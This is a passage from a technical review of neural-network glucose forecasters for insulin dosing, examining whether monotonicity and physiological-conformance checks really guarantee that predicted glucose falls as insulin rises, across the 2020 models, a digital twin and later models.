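Some of the violations may have a simpler cause, a shortage of data. Only about 2% of the doses were above the basal range, and people rarely take a bolus when their glucose is low. M1 and M2 would therefore have had very few examples of a bolus at low glucose, even though each value on its own was within the range of the data. With so few examples, a network's response to insulin could be almost arbitrary, and the wrong direction need not reflect any pattern in the records.

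Researchers could separate these explanations by training the networks on simulated patients with and without meals, or by retraining each network several times from different random starting weights. If meals cause the fault, it should disappear when the training data contain no meals and recur in similar places whenever a network is retrained on data with meals. Kushner and colleagues report one network of each design and neither test, so the meal-bolus explanation remains a hypothesis.

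### What M3's guarantee leaves out

Kushner and colleagues' main conclusion is that monotonicity is hard to guarantee over a wide range of inputs without a suitable layout and restrictions on the weights. Comparing M2 and M3 supports part of this, since the layout failed until they added the restrictions. They did not test other ways of enforcing monotonicity, so the experiment cannot show that this combination is necessary.

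M3's guarantee also has a limit that they do not discuss. It rules out a rise in the forecast when insulin is added, but it does not require a fall. If every insulin weight in M3 were zero, the network would satisfy all the sign restrictions and ignore insulin completely. A newer test in *PMB-NN* (2026), which adds 0.5 to 2 units of insulin, also accepts a forecast that stays the same.

Clipping could push a network's estimate of insulin's effect towards zero. In the linear model of meals and boluses, the effect of insulin that best fit the data was ar − b, which was positive. If the effect cannot be positive, the best fit is zero, because any negative value fits the data worse. The restriction prevents the model from learning that insulin raises glucose, but the model still does not learn from the data how strongly insulin lowers it.

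M3 responded less to insulin than M1 and M2. It may have avoided their false effects, or it may underestimate insulin's real effect, which could lead a controller to give too much insulin. Its RMSE doesn't show which is true, since M1 has the same RMSE but responds very differently to insulin.

M3's design also restricts the shape of its response. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that ReLU networks without negative weights can compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) notes that such networks cannot approximate every monotonic function. M3 has negative insulin weights in its first layer, but for a fixed glucose history its forecast is still convex in the dose. Each additional unit of insulin therefore lowers the forecast by no more than the previous unit did.

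At a large enough dose, the forecast stops falling altogether. An insulin unit in M3's first layer has the form ReLU(b − w·i), where i is the dose and w is positive or zero. If w is positive, the output reaches zero when i = b/w and stays there for all larger doses. An invented example with M3's signs is

F(i) = 100 + 80·ReLU(0.5 − i)

This forecast is 140 mg/dL with no insulin, 100 with half a unit and still 100 with 5 units. A controller with a lower limit of 70 would allow every dose. The real M3 may level off at a much higher dose, but 98% of its training values were below 0.1 units, so the data contained little information about where the forecast should level off.

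A conforming network can also forecast the wrong glucose level before any insulin is added. In case 2, M2 forecasts 181 mg/dL for someone whose glucose is 43. If a conforming network made the same forecast, a controller aiming for 140 would give that person insulin to lower their glucose.

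## Later models that reuse or change the check

M3's sign restrictions control which way a forecast moves when insulin increases, but they don't keep the forecast near the right glucose level. Later researchers tried to control the level, build physiology into the model's structure, or train a network to match it, though only some of them proved anything about insulin.

### Staying close to a trusted model

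Sridhar and colleagues, who presented their method at a conference in June 2023, gave conformance a different meaning. For them, a network conforms if its output stays within a set distance of a trusted reference model. The reference can be a set of equations or a program whose inner workings nobody can inspect. For a racing car, it could be a simple model that encodes Newton's laws. The method has three steps:

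1. Reduce the training data to a small number of representative points, called memories.
2. Use the memories to divide the possible inputs into separate regions.
3. Compute limits on the output for each region, and wrap the network in a program that enforces them.

Sridhar and colleagues tried this on a car, drones and an artificial pancreas. Their networks conformed to the reference models an order of magnitude better than networks trained in the ordinary way or with penalties for breaking the constraints. They also argue that the limits can add only a bounded amount of error, and that using more memories reduces it.

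The guarantee is useful only if the reference is accurate. Suppose the reference forecasts a glucose of 120 mg/dL, the network must stay within 15 mg/dL of that forecast, and the true value turns out to be 160 mg/dL. The network can forecast at most 135 mg/dL, so it will be wrong by at least 25 mg/dL however much data it learns from. This matters for glucose because the equations are hard to fit to one person.

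Staying close to the reference forecast also doesn't guarantee that a network gets the direction of insulin's effect right. Suppose the reference forecasts 120 mg/dL without a dose and 115 with it, and the limit is 10. A network could forecast 112 without the dose and 124 with it, staying within the limit both times while predicting that insulin raises glucose. The direction is certain only when the dose lowers the reference forecast by at least twice the limit, here 20 mg/dL. A basal dose of less than 0.1 units has a much smaller effect than that.

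Researchers have continued to work on constraints that a network cannot break. *HardNet* (2024) enforces algebraic constraints through the network's design. It draws the same contrast with training penalties, which discourage violations but do not rule them out.

Another weakness of the 2020 check is that it passes networks that ignore insulin. Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, which lists eight physiological requirements for a glucose predictor. One is that insulin must lower glucose. Another, which a network that ignores insulin would fail, is that glucose must change by more than a stated amount within a stated time after a bolus.

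### A digital twin made of ten small networks

The most direct reuse of the 2020 check is in a digital twin, a model fitted to one person so that researchers can simulate treatments before trying them. Twins are already close to clinical use. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* describes a six-month randomised trial that used digital twins to adjust people's automated insulin delivery. The adjustments improved their time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

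Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues built digital twins from neural networks in *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (2025). Kushner led the 2020 study, but Sankaranarayanan was not an author of the 2025 paper.

They started from an ODE model that describes how insulin moves from the skin into the blood and then affects glucose. They replaced each of the model's eight equations with a small network that takes the same inputs and predicts the same rate of change. Two more networks describe carbohydrate absorption. Each of the ten networks has one hidden layer of 60 to 248 ReLU units.

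The split makes the check much easier. The ten networks have 1,467 hidden units, and a direct check of a five-hour simulation would involve two copies of them at each of 60 five-minute steps, or about 176,000 on-or-off variables. Checking the largest single network needs only 496.

Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues simulated 323,400 days with the ODE model, which has insulin's effect built in, and trained the ten networks on 60% of the data. They varied the size of the boluses and gave some of them up to 45 minutes after the meal began. The simulation also supplied values for nearly all the hidden quantities, such as insulin in the blood. The effects of meals and insulin were therefore much easier to separate in these data than in the data used to train M1 and M2. If the networks conform, the training data are probably a large part of the reason, since the check came after training and did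 not change the networks.

### From an equation to a test

The first equation describes S₁, the amount of insulin under the skin:

dS₁/dt = u − S₁/t_max

Here u is the rate at which the pump delivers insulin and t_max is the time insulin takes to reach maximum absorption. If t_max is 60 minutes and S₁ is 6 mU/kg (thousandths of a unit per kilogram of body weight), insulin leaves the skin at 0.1 mU/kg per minute. If S₁ is 12 mU/kg, insulin leaves twice as fast.

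The partial derivative of the equation's right-hand side is −1/t_max with respect to S₁ and 1 with respect to u. The network that replaces this equation must therefore give a lower output when S₁ rises and a higher one when u rises. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues required only the signs of these derivatives, not their sizes, because people absorb insulin at different speeds.

They tested each requirement with the two-copy method from 2020, then ran the network on the solver's worst-case inputs to confirm the result. They did this both inside and outside the range of the training data.

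### Which networks passed

Two of the ten networks passed every test. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues call the other eight "partially conformant" and consider their errors insignificant.

| Network | Largest reported error | Input tested |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose in the blood (Q₁) | 0.02 mg/dL | Insulin's effect on glucose distribution (X₁) |
| Glucose in other tissue (Q₂) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ mmol/kg | Insulin's effect on glucose disposal (X₂) |
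| Insulin under the skin (S₁) | 0.01 mU/kg | Insulin from the pump |
| Insulin on its way to the blood (S₂) | 9 × 10⁻⁶ mU/kg | S₁ |
| Insulin in the blood (I) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ mU/L | I |
| X₁ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ per minute | X₁ |
| X₂ | None | |
| Insulin's effect on the liver's glucose production (X₃) | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | X₃ |
| Carbohydrate, first stage (C₁) | None | |
| Carbohydrate, second stage (C₂) | 2 × 10⁻⁸ mmol/kg/min | C₂ |

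This version of the check is slightly less strict than the 2020 one. The solver cannot reliably resolve extremely small differences, so Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues treated any violation smaller than a network's "minimum-viable change" as zero. They set this threshold to the smallest non-zero change over five minutes in the network's training data.

At least one of these tolerances was tiny. The X₁ network failed one test by 7 × 10⁻¹⁹, probably because of rounding error, so "partially conformant" includes some networks with no meaningful fault in that test. But the tolerance weakens the chaining argument, because violations just below it could add up over a large change.

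The errors in the table are hard to interpret for a related reason. Each is the error for one small step in the input, and that step is ten times the smallest possible change. An error that looks negligible in mg/dL could still be as large as the true effect of the step.

The largest glucose error, 0.02 mg/dL, may not be an error, because it comes from a test that a network that has learned the physiology should fail. The equation for blood glucose contains the term −X₁Q₁, and the amount of glucose, Q₁, is always positive, so a higher X₁ always makes blood glucose fall faster. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues tested for a rise as well as a fall because they had rescaled the values and some had become negative. But their rescaling subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, which cannot reverse the direction of an effect. In the test for a fall, the reported error was only 10⁻¹².

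The failure in the S₁ network is more relevant because pump insulin enters the model there. For some inputs, extra insulin from the pump slightly slows the build-up of insulin under the skin. For a 70 kg adult, 0.01 mU/kg is 0.0007 units, less than 1% of a basal dose of 0.1 units. That is reassuring, although the paper does not compare it with the effect the step should have had.

The results for C₂ contain an apparent mistake. Carbohydrate flows from the first stage to the second, so C₂ should grow faster when C₁ is higher and more slowly when C₂ is higher. The published results list the opposite direction for both.

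### Whether insulin lowers glucose in the whole model

Even if all ten parts are correct, the complete model may not predict that extra insulin lowers glucose, because X₁ has opposing effects. It moves glucose from the blood into other tissue, and some of that glucose flows back. A higher X₁ lowers blood glucose directly, but it also raises tissue glucose, which raises blood glucose later.

In the equations, the term X₁Q₁ is subtracted from the blood and added to the tissue, so the glucose that flows back can never exceed the amount that left. The twin has a separate network for each compartment, and the check doesn't require the amount removed from the blood to match the amount added to the tissue. Suppose an increase in X₁ removes 1 mmol of glucose from the blood but adds 2 mmol to the tissue. Both changes have the right sign, but if most of the glucose flows back, the blood ends up with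 more than it would have had without the insulin. Running the two-copy test on the sum of the two outputs would expose a fault like this.

The five-minute steps allow another error. The S₁ network's output must fall as S₁ rises, but nothing limits how steeply. If it fell by 0.3 per minute for each extra unit of S₁, one extra unit now would become 1 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.5 units at the next step, so extra insulin would leave less insulin under the skin. With a t_max of 60 minutes, the true slope is only about −0.017, and a network trained on the equation is unlikely to be so far off.

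Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues do not discuss how the separate results combine. Their evidence about the complete model comes from simulated meals of 30, 60 and 90 grams, each with three bolus sizes, in which larger boluses led to lower glucose after the meal. The comparison shows the median and the middle half of the twins, so individual twins could respond the wrong way without this being visible.

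### The personal correction and the test on 394 people

Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues turned the general model into a twin by adding a second network for each person, with three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units. At each step, this network adjusts the rate at which blood glucose changes. Its inputs include heart rate, sleep and the time of day, as well as X₁ and X₃, two of the quantities that represent insulin's effect.

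The correction can therefore undo what the check established. If a rise in X₁ lowers the checked network's glucose prediction by 2 mg/dL and increases the correction by 3 mg/dL, the twin predicts a rise of 1 mg/dL. The correction network was also trained on real records, where meals and boluses occur together. The paper reports no conformance check on this network and no restriction on its signs. The paper does argue that the larger network doesn't overfit, but that is a separate concern.

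The meal records suggest how unreliable such data can be. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues compared the 44,133 meals participants had reported with boluses and with the output of a program that detects meals from glucose readings. Only 11,205 meals kept their original size and time. The program can make mistakes too, but the result makes it more plausible that unlogged or mistimed meals distorted what the 2020 networks learned.

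The twins represented 394 pump users from a four-week exercise study. The first two weeks of each person's data were for training and the rest for testing, in five-hour stretches:

| Share of time | Observed | Checked network alone | Complete twins | ODE model fitted to each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In range (70–180 mg/dL) | 74.4% | 65.6% | 75.1% | 71.9% |
| Below range | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
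| Above range | 22.6% | 33.1% | 22.4% | 21.0% |

The complete twins' averages were statistically equivalent to the observed ones for time in range and time above range (within 5 percentage points) and for time below range (within 1 point). But the checked network alone gave an average time in range nearly 9 points too low, so the close match depends on the correction network, which nobody checked.

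The match was also weaker around meals, when an error about insulin would matter most. The twins spent 1.9% of that time below range, compared with 3.4% for the real people, a difference outside the margin.

The test also replayed the insulin that people had actually taken, so it did not measure what would have happened with a different dose, which is what a twin is built to predict. *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* warns that small biases can remain "predictively acceptable" under past treatment and still lead to unsafe control when the treatment changes.

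The same check could cover the correction network and the blood glucose network together. They have 472 hidden units in total, so two copies would need 944 on-or-off variables for each person, which may make the check slow. Sign restrictions like M3's on the correction network's X₁ and X₃ inputs would require no search and would prevent the correction from reversing the direct effect of those inputs.

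### Physiology in current glucose forecasting

Newer forecasting models also combine networks with physiology, usually without a proof. *Knowledge-guided recurrent neural networks for glucose–insulin dynamics modeling* (De Carli, Licini and colleagues, 2026) organises a network into compartments. *PhysioSeq2Seq* (Tran, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), whose team overlaps with that of the 2025 twins, chooses the best match from 300 ODE models and gives its internal states to a network as extra inputs. At four hours, this reduced the average error only from 39.5 to 39.3 mg/dL. The network can use these states in any way, so it could still learn the wrong effect of insulin.

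*PMB-NN*, from October 2026, adds physiology to the training. A network and a short equation both forecast glucose, and training penalises the network when its forecast differs from the equation's or from the measured value. In the equation, active insulin always lowers glucose and carbohydrate always raises it. But the final forecast comes from the network alone, so it can still violate these relationships.

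The researchers therefore tested the response to insulin directly. They took recorded moments when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL, added a correction bolus of 2 units to the inputs, and counted how often the forecast fell or stayed the same. The data came from 25 people with automated pumps.

| Model | Average error at 60 minutes (mg/dL), with basal records | Expected response to a 2-unit correction |
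|---|---|---|
| GRU network | 23.0 | 11% |
| Same network as *PMB-NN*, without the equation | 23.7 | 71% |
| Transformer | 24.3 | 41% |
| LSTM network | 24.4 | 1% |
| *PMB-NN* | 25.0 | 85% |
| Equation alone | 28.0 | 100% |

The response figures are medians across people, forecast lengths and recording periods. They come from newer networks and different data, and they support the main finding from 2020. The GRU, a network designed for sequences, had the lowest error here but responded correctly in only 11% of cases.

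These networks received carbohydrate records, so the lack of meal inputs cannot be the whole explanation. *PMB-NN* suggests another cause. An automated pump may give more insulin because glucose is already rising, and a network can learn to associate insulin with rising glucose. M1 and M2 did best at high glucose, where several of these networks do badly. Where a network fails may therefore depend on how the people or pumps in its data set insulin doses.

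The 85% comes from particular doses and recorded histories, so it doesn't guarantee anything about other inputs. The response was also weak, with a 2-unit correction lowering the median 60-minute forecast by 3.9 mg/dL. When the researchers instead added 2 units to the insulin already active in the body, the forecast fell by only 0.36 mg/dL and moved in the expected direction in 57% of cases.

Part of the difficulty is in the training, because the changes to the network that would best fit the recorded glucose were almost the opposite of those that would bring it closer to the equation. One variant also fitted the equation to the measured glucose and halved the penalty for disagreement. It was no more accurate overall, and it followed the expected direction less often in three of the test settings.
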